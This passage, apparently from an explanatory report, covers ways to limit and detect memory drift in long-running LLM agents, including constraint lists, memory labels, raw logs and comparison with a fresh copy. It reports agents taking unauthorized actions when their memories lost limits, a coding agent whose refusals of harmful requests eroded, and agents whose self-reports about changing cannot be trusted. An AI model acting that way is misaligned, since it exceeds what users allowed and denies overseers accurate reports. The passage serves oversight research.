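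Some measures restrict drift without preventing much adaptation. A program can copy a user's constraints into a separate list that summaries cannot alter, and it can label each memory with its source and limits. In the tests that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews, the separate list preserved most constraints, and the labels eliminated unauthorized actions caused by missing limits. A reminder alone is a weak safeguard. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%.

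Keeping raw transcripts and writing new lessons for each task also seems promising. Across nine settings, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 59.9% of the time with this method, compared with 49.0% when they relied on stored lessons. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes periodically checking an agent's current memory against an unalterable log, but its argument is conceptual and it doesn't test the idea. Raw records also grow without limit and go out of date. The same review of long-running agents reports that memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

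Finally, a developer can regularly compare the working agent with a fresh copy with an empty memory. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which is about replacing one model with another, counts a difference as drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. It also warns against relying on the agent's own account of whether it has changed.

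This comparison can take a lot of work. If a fresh screening agent invites 60% of borderline applicants and the working agent now invites 70%, the developer would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would then have to decide whether she wanted the change, since a change can be an improvement. The hospital-records agent with a strictly selected memory behaved very differently from one that had learned nothing, and resetting it would have made it wrong more often.
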